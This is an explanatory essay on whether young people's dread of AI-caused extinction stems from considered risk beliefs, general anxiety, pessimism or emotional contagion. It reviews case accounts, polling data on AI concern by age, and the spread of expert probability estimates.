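# Young people's fear of AI catastrophe: considered belief or general anxiety?

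## The question and the explanations on offer

AI dread is recurring distress at the thought that artificial intelligence will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Some teenagers and students say they feel something like it, and adults disagree about where it comes from. One view is that these young people have looked at a danger, or listened to people who have, and drawn a frightening conclusion. The rival view is that they were already anxious or gloomy, or picked up the fear from others, and that AI merely became the focus of that feeling.

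Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later left. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes in August 2025, as Landymore recounts in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or surpasses human intelligence. Blair said she was concerned because she thought a large majority of scenarios end in human extinction, given how people are working towards AGI. She took a job as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

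A younger case comes from LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Under an essay called *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, a commenter who gave their age as 15 wrote, "I'm not even sure I'll have a normal high school experience, let alone college." They thought something like superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) would more likely than not arrive before they graduated. As evidence, they said that a chatbot had failed at their algebra homework a year earlier, and that such systems now seemed to be doing doctoral mathematics. They wrote of a world that "may not exist" by graduation, which could mean several things, and the comment never mentions extinction.

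Strad, a new graduate in a technology job, gave a different explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a neighbouring site. Strad feared mass job loss, extreme inequality and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend), but then noticed the same train of thought about being laid off, the end of a lease with roommates and getting injured while climbing. Strad concluded that the AI anxiety was "a symptom of a greater discomfort I have with impermanence." Blair attributes the fear to the danger itself, while Strad attributes it to a habit of mind. But people can be wrong about why they are afraid, so neither account settles the question, even for the person who wrote it.

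### What counts as an AI catastrophe

From here on, "AI catastrophe" means human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. People might cause one by using powerful AI as a weapon, or AI systems might escape human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes both under "doom." Losing a career to AI is not a catastrophe in this sense, however bad it is for the person.

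The distinction matters because much of what is called young people's fear of AI is not fear of catastrophe. In *AI and Existential Dread*, Edgington and Nelson (2026) write about adolescents in clinics, but the distress they describe is about being replaceable or having no purpose. They also acknowledge that large studies are scarce. Scott Anthony, who teaches at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that he understood his students' concerns and partly shared them, but his own worry was that people who hand their thinking to AI lose the ability to think critically. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Coleman (2026) writes that therapists report more clients with worries about AI, and one of them speaks of an "existential threat", but these are clients in general, and Coleman doesn't give their ages.

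Psychologists' questionnaires on *AI anxiety* add to the confusion because they mostly measure unease about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its misuse, and humanlike machines. A student could score high on all of these without ever having thought about extinction.

### The four explanations

A *considered risk belief* is a belief about the risk that rests on reasons or on informed trust in experts, and that would change if the evidence changed. It does not require technical knowledge. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and a student who has never read a paper on AI can reasonably give that some weight. A *probability judgment* is a person's estimate, in numbers or words, of how likely an event is within a stated time. Someone can make one without holding a considered risk belief, since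 anyone can repeat a number without understanding it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly." A student who turns this into a one-in-four chance of dying has made a probability judgment, but has misunderstood the estimate behind it, so the student's trust is not informed.

*General anxiety* is a tendency to worry about many things, which everyone has to some degree. Most people who have a lot of it do not have generalized anxiety disorder, a diagnosis with much stricter conditions. Unease about AI does not have to come from either. Blashki (2026), in *'I think I have AI anxiety'*, describes a patient with a lasting unease about AI who, in this doctor's view, was not showing clinical anxiety. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, a forum post, applies the anxiety explanation to extinction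 fears, claiming that extreme doomsday stories often grow out of a disposition to paranoia, obsessive fear and worst-case thinking. The post is about believers of any age.

*Future pessimism* is the expectation that the world or one's own prospects will get worse, whether or not this causes anxiety. It is easy to confuse with general anxiety, but a pessimist may be calm, while an anxious person may worry about things without expecting them to turn out badly, often private things such as exams or a parent's health. Some cases could fit either description. In *I'm Terrified of Human Extinction*, a young physics forum poster called Thinkaholic feared climate change, resource scarcity and advanced AI together. All three concern humanity's future, so either a bleak outlook or an anxious temperament could explain the list. Knowing whether Thinkaholic also worried about private matters such as exams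 would help to tell which.

*Emotional contagion* means taking on another person's emotion through exposure to it, without being given a reason. *Social learning*, a related process, means acquiring a belief from others because one treats what they say as evidence. Contagion transmits only a feeling, so it cannot produce a considered belief about risk, as social learning from well-chosen experts can.

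The same post often provides some evidence of danger and is also alarming to read. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who was scrolling through AI insiders' warnings of human extinction on the walk home from her children's school and stopped in the street. *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, by an English literature graduate who gives no age there, is a harder case. The writer had absorbed podcasts, forum posts and threads explaining that "for reasons I don't understand" everyone would soon die, or that there was nothing to worry about, and compared this to getting diagnoses from about 30 doctors. The graduate was trying to learn from people who seemed to know, so the fear is not pure contagion. But a person who cannot tell which expert to trust cannot base a belief on informed trust, and the fear stays anyway.

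### How all four can be true of one person

Leila, an invented student, is seventeen. She has followed the public argument about AI for a year and thinks there is perhaps a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2045, mainly because researchers she has reason to trust say something similar. She has also been a worrier since primary school, about tests and her mother driving at night. She expects her generation to be poorer than her parents' and the climate to get worse. Two of her friends send her frightening clips at midnight, and she sleeps badly afterwards whether or not the clips contain anything new.

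Leila's dread probably has no single cause. Her belief explains why the fear is about AI, and her temperament may explain why a 10 percent chance keeps her awake when a classmate with the same estimate sleeps soundly. If the dread needs both, nobody can say how much of it comes from each, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area comes from its length. The causes can also strengthen each other, since a worrier may click on more warnings and a pessimist may find a high estimate easier to believe.

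The explanations differ on what would happen if one thing changed. Suppose Leila learned of strong evidence that the risk was nearer 1 percent. If her dread shrank, her belief about the risk was causing some of it. If her dread stayed the same or shifted to another subject, the belief was causing little of it.

| Explanation | Does distress follow the person's own probability? | Does it change with knowledge? | Does it come with unrelated worries? | What moves it? |
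|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered risk belief | Yes, more distress at higher estimates | Yes, up or down depending on what the person learns | No more than in anyone else | Evidence, including a change of mind among trusted experts |
| General anxiety | Weakly; even a tiny chance can be enough | Little, and reassurance wears off | Yes, including private matters such as health and exams | Mostly the person's own good and bad periods |
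| Future pessimism | The estimate may be high while distress is low | Little, unless the whole outlook changes | With gloom about the climate or the economy, less with private worries | The general outlook, slowly |
| Emotional contagion | No; the fear can exist without any estimate | Little, because no reasons came with it | Only with whatever else alarms the same people | Other people's alarm, even without new evidence |

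Real cases are harder to separate than the table suggests. An anxious person may raise their estimate because they feel afraid, and then their distress will match the probability they give even though neither came from reasoning. The last column is also ambiguous, because an expert's alarm is evidence of danger and can also be frightening in itself. If Leila becomes more frightened after hearing Hinton, that fits two rows of the table. A better test would be whether the same words frighten her as much when they come from someone with no expertise, or whether she calms down when an expert she trusts lowers an estimate.

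### What a correlation can and cannot show

Most of the available evidence on this question consists of correlations. A *correlation*, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. At 1 they rise together in a perfect straight line, at -1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of variation the two measures have in common. If general anxiety and fear of AI correlated at 0.3, they would share 9 percent of their variation (0.3 squared is 0.09), so even a real correlation of that size would leave 91 percent of the variation between people in fear of AI unexplained.

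Abrams (2026), in *The kids are right about AI*, points out that young people use AI the most and are also the most opposed to it, and calls this "a noteworthy correlation." This compares age groups, so it does not show that the heaviest users among the young are the most hostile. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core*, an April 2026 newsletter about Gen Z (roughly, people born from 1997 to 2012), reports survey findings that those aged 14 to 21 use AI more regularly than those aged 22 and over, and are less anxious about it. The two findings do not contradict each other, because opposition and anxiety are different measures, but the second is hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI makes people fear it.

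If a survey taken at one time finds that anxious students fear AI more, it also can't show why. Their anxiety may have come first and led them to fear AI, or months of dread about AI may have made them anxious. Bad sleep or a failed job search might have increased both the anxiety and the fear. And if the questionnaires on anxiety and AI both ask how often a person feels worried, some of the correlation comes from asking nearly the same question twice.

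Researchers can narrow this down by questioning the same students again a year later to see which measure changed first, although a third factor may still be changing both. An experiment would give stronger evidence. If researchers give a new argument about the risk to a randomly chosen half of a group, and the two halves then differ in fear, the argument is the likely cause. Researchers can't randomly assign students an anxious temperament. As the closest substitute, they could treat anxious students for their anxiety without discussing AI and see whether their fear of AI also fell.

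### Where a fear comes from and whether it is justified

None of this would establish whether young people are right to be afraid. A fear is *fitting* if its object is dangerous and the fear is in proportion to the danger, whatever caused the fear. A nervous lodger who thinks he smells smoke every night is right on the night the house is burning, and a calm student who reads carefully and reasons well can still end up with a false belief because the experts were wrong.

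People who argue about Blair tend to treat the two questions as one. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, was talking about the danger when he called outright extinction far-fetched and said AGI was extremely unlikely to come within five years, as Landymore reports. Vincent James Hooper was talking mainly about the cause of the fear when he wrote in a Times of Israel blog that students like Blair are not just reacting to science fiction but "responding to credible voices in the field." Both could be right, since a person can respond sensibly to credible people who turn out to be mistaken.

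The forum post on paranoia comes close to making the opposite mistake. Even if many believers in AI doom were prone to paranoia, that would not change the risk. The post's other argument is that earlier alarms about cloning and genetic engineering proved overblown. This does bear on the danger, but only loosely, because AI may not resemble those technologies.

In one way, the cause of the fear does matter to whether it is justified. If thousands of students each examined the arguments and came away afraid, an outsider could learn a little about the arguments from their fear. But if the students picked up the fear from one another, the outsider would learn nothing beyond what the first frightened person knew.

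### Who has taken which side

Most of the writers who publicly defend the young are not defending a fear of extinction. Abrams writes about AI in general. Tangermann (2026) does too, in *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way*, which credits young people with "plenty of valid concerns" and lists data centres' damage to the environment, weaker critical thinking and chatbot users' delusions. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen call young adults "scared and unprepared" but also "rightly unnerved", referring to the job market for graduates. Only Hooper is plainly writing about students and extinction.

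On the other side, Moneywise reports the view that doom talk creates real anxiety, especially in younger people who already have mental-health problems. It quotes Thomas Prommer, a technology executive, as saying that "leaning into existential dread distorts public perception." The article, which is mostly about jobs, combines two explanations: general anxiety and the spread of alarm. Two other pieces, again about AI in general, fit the pessimism explanation better. The Up and Up treats worry about AI, the economy, the climate and wellbeing as "all part of the same puzzle." Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, see the backlash as continuing a decade of falling youth trust in technology companies. Neither piece calls young people irrational, and people can have good reasons for losing trust in an industry.

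*You will be OK*, by Boaz Barak, is harder to place. Barak, a professor who also works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at an AI company, wrote the post for young LessWrong readers after seeing the essay on turning 20. It covers both extinction and the economy. Barak argues that someone who faces a chance X of doom and cannot control it should live for the remaining 1-X, as Americans and Russians did under the threat of nuclear war. This advice about how to handle a fear could be good even if the fear is fitting. In the replies, Barak denied thinking that the young were "over reacting."

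One reader, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction from AI, was not comforted. Speaking mainly about work and money, this reader said that young people were reacting to the uncertainty itself. Experts as decorated as Barak make wildly different predictions, the reader argued, so people can no longer simply trust experts, and those who are not equipped to make up their own minds "surrender to dread." If that is right, some of the fear doesn't fit any one explanation. These people honestly try to form a considered belief, fail, and are left with distress but no settled estimate, which would look very much like anxiety in a survey.

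## How many young people fear an AI catastrophe

At the start of April 2026, 43 percent of American adults under 30 told YouGov (2026), an online polling company, that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. That was about the same as the 44 percent among people aged 65 and over. The poll doesn't show how many young adults have AI dread, because someone can be somewhat concerned about extinction but rarely think about it. It also didn't include anyone under 18.

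### Four things a poll can measure

Polls on this subject measure four different things, and news reports often run them together.

The broadest survey questions are about general concern. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports how many Americans feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, a question the Pew Research Center has asked since 2021. A student can answer "more concerned" just because chatbots seem to be ruining essay-writing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, includes a similar question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers whether people think AI does more harm than good, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers whether they expect its effect on the United States to be good or bad. Those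 last two questions are more about people's judgments than their feelings, but they are just as general.

Believing that AI could cause extinction is different from fearing it. In September 2026, YouGov (2026) asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect, and a person can call it realistic without feeling much about it. YouGov (2025) asked American adults to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent picked nuclear war and 34 percent climate change. This question doesn't measure whether people believe extinction is a realistic prospect, because someone who thinks humanity is quite safe can still say which danger is the biggest.

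Worry about extinction is a feeling about one specific outcome. YouGov's April question measured it, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, measured it with a question on whether future AI systems could threaten human survival. Both questions use the word "concerned", as Pew does, so the results are easy to confuse.

Distress that affects daily life comes closest to AI dread. To measure it, pollsters would have to ask people how often they find themselves thinking about extinction, and whether those thoughts keep them from sleeping, studying or making plans. The large American polls on AI do not seem to ask this.

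Leila and her calm classmate, who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, might both call it a realistic prospect. Leila would probably say she was very concerned and the classmate that he was not very concerned, and only Leila would report losing sleep. (At seventeen, neither would be in any of the polls in the table.)

| Poll of US adults | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, June 2026 | General concern: more concerned than excited | 55% of ages 18–29; 59% of ages 65+ |
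| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | General concern: very or somewhat concerned | 78% of those born 1997–2008; 82% of those born 1946–1964 |
| Gallup, 2026 | General verdict: more harm than good | 47% of ages 18–29; 39% of all adults |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | General verdict: bad for the US over ten years | 47% of ages 18–29; 30% of ages 65+ |
| YouGov, April 2026 | Worry that AI will end the human race | 43% of ages 18–29; 44% of ages 65+ |
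| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Worry that AI could threaten human survival | 73% of all adults |

### General concern about AI

Pew has the longest series. The figures are the percentage in each age group who felt more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
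| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose sharply in every age group between 2022 and 2023. It then roughly levelled off among people aged 30 to 49 and those over 65, and fell among those aged 50 to 64. It kept rising only among the under-30s, by 16 points from 2024 to 2026. The under-30s started out much less concerned than the over-65s and are now nearly as concerned. They are now more concerned than people aged 50 to 64, partly because concern in that group fell 12 points from its peak.

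Young adults are now about as concerned as other adults, but they reached that level later and their concern is still rising. The share who are more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11 percent now, compared with 4 percent of people over 65. Quinnipiac's figures from March also show little difference by age. Around four in five people were concerned in every generation except the oldest, those born before 1946, of whom 72 percent were concerned.

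Young people differ more from other adults when pollsters ask what AI will do. In the 2023 Gallup and Bentley University survey, 30 percent of adults under 30 said AI did more harm than good, compared with 40 percent of all adults. By 2026 under-30s were more likely than adults overall to say this, after an 11-point rise among them in a single year. Over the same year, the share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 percent.

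Annenberg, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also asked about specific areas of life. Young adults expected worse effects than the oldest group in nearly all of them, often by a wide margin. In the summer of 2026, 67 percent of those under 30 expected AI to be bad for the environment, compared with 35 percent of those over 65. On education, the figures were 51 and 29 percent. Part of the gap is because older people expect more benefits. In the spring, 63 percent of those over 65 thought AI would be good for medical research, compared with 43 percent of those under 30. Older people can therefore be concerned about AI and still think it will do the country some good, which may be why the oldest adults look worried in Pew's series and fairly relaxed in Annenberg's.

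Annenberg covered thirteen areas, from household utility bills to competition with China, but not human extinction or loss of control over AI. These results show that many young Americans have a low opinion of AI, but people can easily hold that opinion without fearing for their lives.

### Jobs

Much of the concern is about work, and on this subject young people are more pessimistic than older people. McClain and Park report that in Pew's June survey, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 61 percent in 2024. Among those over 65, 63 percent expected this. Gallup also found a rise among under-30s, from 62 to 75 percent in one year. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities fell steadily with age, from 81 percent of Generation Z (there, adults born from 1997 to 2008) to 57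 percent of the oldest generation.

The evidence is mixed on how many young people fear for their own jobs, as opposed to expecting other people to lose theirs. In May 2026, 60 percent of adults under 30 told YouGov (2026) that they were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they relied on, and younger adults worried about this more than older ones. But when Annenberg asked in the spring whether people feared losing their own job or some of their hours to AI, 29 percent of those under 30 were worried, compared with 44 percent of those aged 30 to 49. The wording probably explains some of the difference, because YouGov's question included jobs that a person's family depended on. A 20-year-old may not care much about losing a part-time job but still worry that a parent will lose theirs.

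In the same YouGov poll, younger adults were less concerned than older ones about the pace of AI development. The view that AI is moving too fast is therefore not especially common among young people, which matters when reading polls of all adults, such as the one in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), where 64 percent held that view.

Fear of job loss is also much more common than fear of extinction. In YouGov's April poll, 45 percent of all adults were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs, and 18 percent about it ending the human race. The nearest comparison for under-30s comes from two polls taken about a month apart. In one, 60 percent were worried about jobs they relied on, and in the other, 43 percent were worried about extinction. That is still a sizable share, and many people must have both worries.

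### Human survival

The two polls that asked about survival got very different answers. In September, 73 percent of American adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38 percent were very concerned. In April, YouGov had found that 45 percent of adults were concerned about the end of the human race, and 18 percent of all adults were very concerned.

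The 28-point gap between the two polls, taken six months apart, partly reflects differences in wording and method. Something that "could potentially threaten" survival is easier to be concerned about than something that "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", since people can survive a threat. Quinnipiac's interviewers telephone people at random, and only about 2 percent of those they reached gave no answer to this question. YouGov surveys volunteers online and lets them tick "not sure", which 18 percent did. Leaving those people out would raise YouGov's figure to about 55 percent and close some of the gap. Real change could account for part of the rest, because Quinnipiac's poll followed what its release describes as recent warnings about rogue AI agents, but these two polls can't show how much.

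Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own. Fifty-two percent chose the first and 33 percent the second. Either could end in catastrophe as defined here, but the 73 percent figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans are deeply worried about a machine takeover. It also covers adults of all ages and doesn't measure young people's views separately.

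YouGov's April poll does give results by age, and young adults were no more likely than older ones to be very or somewhat concerned. The shares were 43 percent at 18 to 29, 43 percent at 30 to 44, 48 percent at 45 to 64 and 44 percent at 65 and over. Only 282 people under 30 answered the question, which gives their figure a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Just 8 percent of the under-30s were "not at all concerned", compared with 17 to 20 percent in each older group, and that difference is probably not due to chance. More of them chose "not very concerned" or "not sure" instead.

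Adults under 30 were no more frightened by AI in general, either. From a list of feelings about advances in AI, 20 percent of them picked "scared", compared with 24 percent of adults over 65. The younger group was also less likely to pick "concerned" and much more likely to pick "excited" or "impressed".

The age groups did look different in 2023, when YouGov found that 60 percent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those over 65. Concern appears to have since fallen among the young and risen among the old, but the results may not be comparable. In 2023 YouGov asked how concerned people were only if they had first said such an outcome was plausible, while the April 2026 poll had no such filter. People who say that the young are especially afraid of extinction may be relying on the 2023 figures. A later change seems to run along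 political lines, with concern rising since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

In the 2023 polling, fewer people were concerned about the human race ending than about AI ending it, even though the first includes the second. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as likelier than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause seems to make people more worried, which would affect all of these numbers. The 2026 polling may show a trace of the same effect. Some weeks before the April poll, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race and found 41 percent of adults concerned, slightly fewer than the 45 percent for AI, although a gap that small could be chance. If the question itself creates some of the concern, fewer than 43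 percent of young adults would bring up extinction unprompted.

Age may be a poor guide to who is afraid. Clearer Thinking tried to predict people's concern about AI from their demographics and could explain only 8 percent of the variation. Being a woman and being spiritual were the only traits that noticeably improved the prediction, and neither improved it much.

The best clue to how many young adults could have AI dread is an April YouGov poll in which 15 percent of under-30s said they were very concerned about the end of the human race. Someone in recurring distress over extinction would presumably choose that answer, so 15 percent is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Because the sample was small, the limit could be anywhere from about 10 to 20 percent, and it may have risen since, given Quinnipiac's September result. Most of the people who chose that answer may not be in distress,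 since people can be very concerned about something without being distressed by it.

### Minors

The polls in the table cover only adults. Their young-adult groups combine people in different circumstances, such as first-year students and 29-year-olds with mortgages, and a 15-year-old might not answer like either.

Most of what is known about teenagers concerns AI in general. The Up and Up found that Gen Z's under-22s are less anxious about AI than its older members. That group includes minors, but it combines 14-year-olds with people old enough to vote. If anything, the finding counts against the idea that fear of AI is greatest among the youngest. Pew published a study of teenagers' use and views of AI in February 2026, and McClain and Park mention that it also found worry about job loss. This is notable because most teenagers don't have careers yet, but it doesn't show how many fear extinction.

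No survey seems to have measured distress about extinction from AI in a representative sample of minors. A 15-year-old's comment on LessWrong doubting there would be a normal high school experience is evidence that some teenagers think this way. How many do is unknown, and people who post on a forum about AI risk are a very unrepresentative sample for estimating it.

A fairly cheap survey could measure how many young people fear an AI catastrophe. It would first ask teenagers what, if anything, worries them about AI, and let them answer in their own words before anyone mentioned extinction. It would then ask about extinction directly, followed by how often they think about it and whether it interferes with sleep or school. The first question would show how often teenagers bring up catastrophe alongside jobs, schoolwork and creativity. The last questions would distinguish teenagers who find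 the idea alarming when an adult mentions it from those for whom it is an ongoing worry.

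## Whether young people hold a probability of catastrophe and feel in proportion to it

A student who says there is a 50 percent chance that AI will end humanity may have made an estimate, or may just mean "I don't know". If young people's fear is a considered belief, their distress should rise and fall with their own estimate of the risk, but researchers can only test this on people who have made an estimate.

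### What counts as having an estimate

If someone's stated chance of catastrophe reflects a real probability judgment, they should give roughly the same answer a month later unless they have learned something new. They should give a higher chance for the next fifty years than for the next ten, because anything that happens within ten years also happens within fifty. Their answer should also stay roughly the same when the question is worded differently.

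Even answers about the distant future can be stable. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). When panelists answered a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 again after a year, 74 percent came within one point of their first answer, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Estimates of extinction may be less steady. In Rodriguez and Harris's 2024 interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director discusses a tournament it held in 2022. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6 percent when the tournament began and 3 percent when it ended. Karger couldn't say whether debate or the news had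 changed their minds.

Public polls usually interview different people each time, so they show only whether a group's views have shifted overall. In YouGov's polls, for example, concern among American liberals has risen from 42 to 61 percent since 2023, while concern among conservatives has barely changed, though both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress. Liberals may have trusted the warnings more, or some of the answers may reflect what people think of technology companies.

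The public distinguishes reasonably well between longer and shorter periods when judging the risk of extinction from AI. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults and estimated that 9 percent of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. The share should be higher for the longer period, as it was, but people answered both questions in one sitting, which makes it easier to be consistent.

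However, asking the question differently can greatly lower the public's estimates. Karger's team asked several hundred people recruited online for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2 percent, or 1 in 50. When the researchers showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their real probabilities and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

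Neither number can be taken at face value. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that was left. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" and looked for a number to match. Karger also recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and extinction. Asked whether that meant a zero chance, she said maybe 15 percent. If a senior official can use 15 percent to express optimism, it is hard to know what a teenager means by "10 percent." Karger's team had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, so those groups' answers might also depend on how the question is asked.

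### What people answer

The best set of percentages from the public is also from 2023. In June of that year, Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. They estimated that the median answer among all American adults would be 15 percent and the most common answer around 1 percent. They also estimated that 13 percent would say there was no chance at all, while a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up to 26 percent. A journalist could report any of these figures as what Americans believe, but each would give a different impression.

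More recent polls mostly have people answer in words, such as "somewhat likely," instead of numbers. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). A poll for Politico that September found that most Americans saw a risk of AI destroying humanity, and about two-thirds saw at least a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, gives a fuller breakdown in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026): 17 percent thought it almost certain,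 46 percent saw a large or moderate risk, 15 percent a small one, and 7 percent none.

The figures are 53 percent, then 27, then 78 if everyone who saw any risk is counted. Belief in extinction probably didn't halve over one winter and then nearly triple over one summer. The September poll did come days after an Anthropic researcher publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, as Axios reported. But it also counted people who saw only a small risk, which could include someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000. The gap between the two polls that asked what was "likely" is harder to explain, though one sampled all adults and the other registered voters, and "destroy humanity" may sound less final than extinction.

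There is better evidence that the idea itself has spread. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next hundred years, without mentioning AI. The share of American respondents who name AI has risen from about 7 percent early on to 34 percent now. Rethink Priorities points out that an open question like this prevents people from choosing a danger they had never thought of. About a third of American adults now seem to connect AI with extinction unprompted, whether or not they have a probability in mind.

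Few of these results include ages. In Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023, the younger people were, the more inclined they were to think extinction from AI at all likely. Two months later, Jamie E and Moss asked about a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most people in every age group supported it, but those aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that around 40 percent of the 273 Harvard undergraduates who answered a student survey in 2024 agreed with the same statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters the year before.

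Young adults in 2023 may therefore have found extinction more believable than older people did, but less urgent. That would be surprising if much of their generation had considered the risk and judged it to be high. The results are also two or three years old, and none covers minors.

### Fifty percent, and the fear of dying soon

In ordinary speech, "fifty-fifty" often means that nobody knows. When surveys let people write in any number for a probability, a suspiciously large share write 50. *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), by Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, argues that many of these answers express uncertainty rather than an estimate.

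A modest number of such answers can distort an average. Suppose that 80 students out of 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50. The average is then (80 × 5 + 20 × 50) / 100, or 14 percent, which is not an estimate that any of the students gave.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a talk that Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer for the chance of extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent, which the survey form labelled "roughly a coin flip". Only 17 percent were very or completely confident in their answer. Some of those who chose the coin-flip option had surely thought hard about the question and arrived at about 50 percent, but others may have chosen it because they found the question unanswerable. The result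 is weak evidence about young people in any case, since 13 of the 89 people surveyed were students and all 89 had chosen to attend.

A further difficulty is that teenagers greatly overestimate their chance of dying from any cause. For *Adolescents' Perceived Risk of Dying* (2010), Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed a national sample of 3,436 Americans aged 14 to 18 and a regional sample of 256 seventh and ninth graders. They asked the teenagers how likely they were to die within the next year and before the age of 20. In the national survey, the average answer for the next year was close to 20 percent. The true figure at that age is below 0.1 percent, so the teenagers overstated it roughly two hundredfold.

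However, teenagers who reported direct threats, such as living in an unsafe neighbourhood, gave higher numbers than those who felt safe. *Adolescent Expectations of Early Death Predict Adult Risk Behaviors* (Nguyen, Villaveces and colleagues, 2012) linked teenagers' expected chance of living to 35 with suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and drug use in adulthood. Even if a teenager's expectation of dying young is badly wrong, it may still reflect something important about their life.

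If a 15-year-old says there is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, the number means little by itself. Researchers could interpret it better if they also asked the teenager for the chance of dying in a car accident, or of dying from any cause before 30. A teenager who answers 20 percent to everything has a general sense of danger, while one who answers 1 percent for accidents and 20 percent for AI has at least singled AI out. The comparison would also help with anxious people, who may overestimate many dangers at once.

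### What experts answer

A young person who wants to rely on experts can find one who supports almost any probability of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 review, lists estimates of 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95 percent from Soares' co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 20 percent from Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, considers the probability effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Some of these people mean extinction and others include permanent disempowerment, but that difference can't account for such a wide range.

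Large groups of people surveyed give lower estimates than the best-known pessimists do. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question on extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Kestin and Soares report that the 1,321 researchers who got this version of the question gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. As with the public, a minority with high estimates raised the mean.

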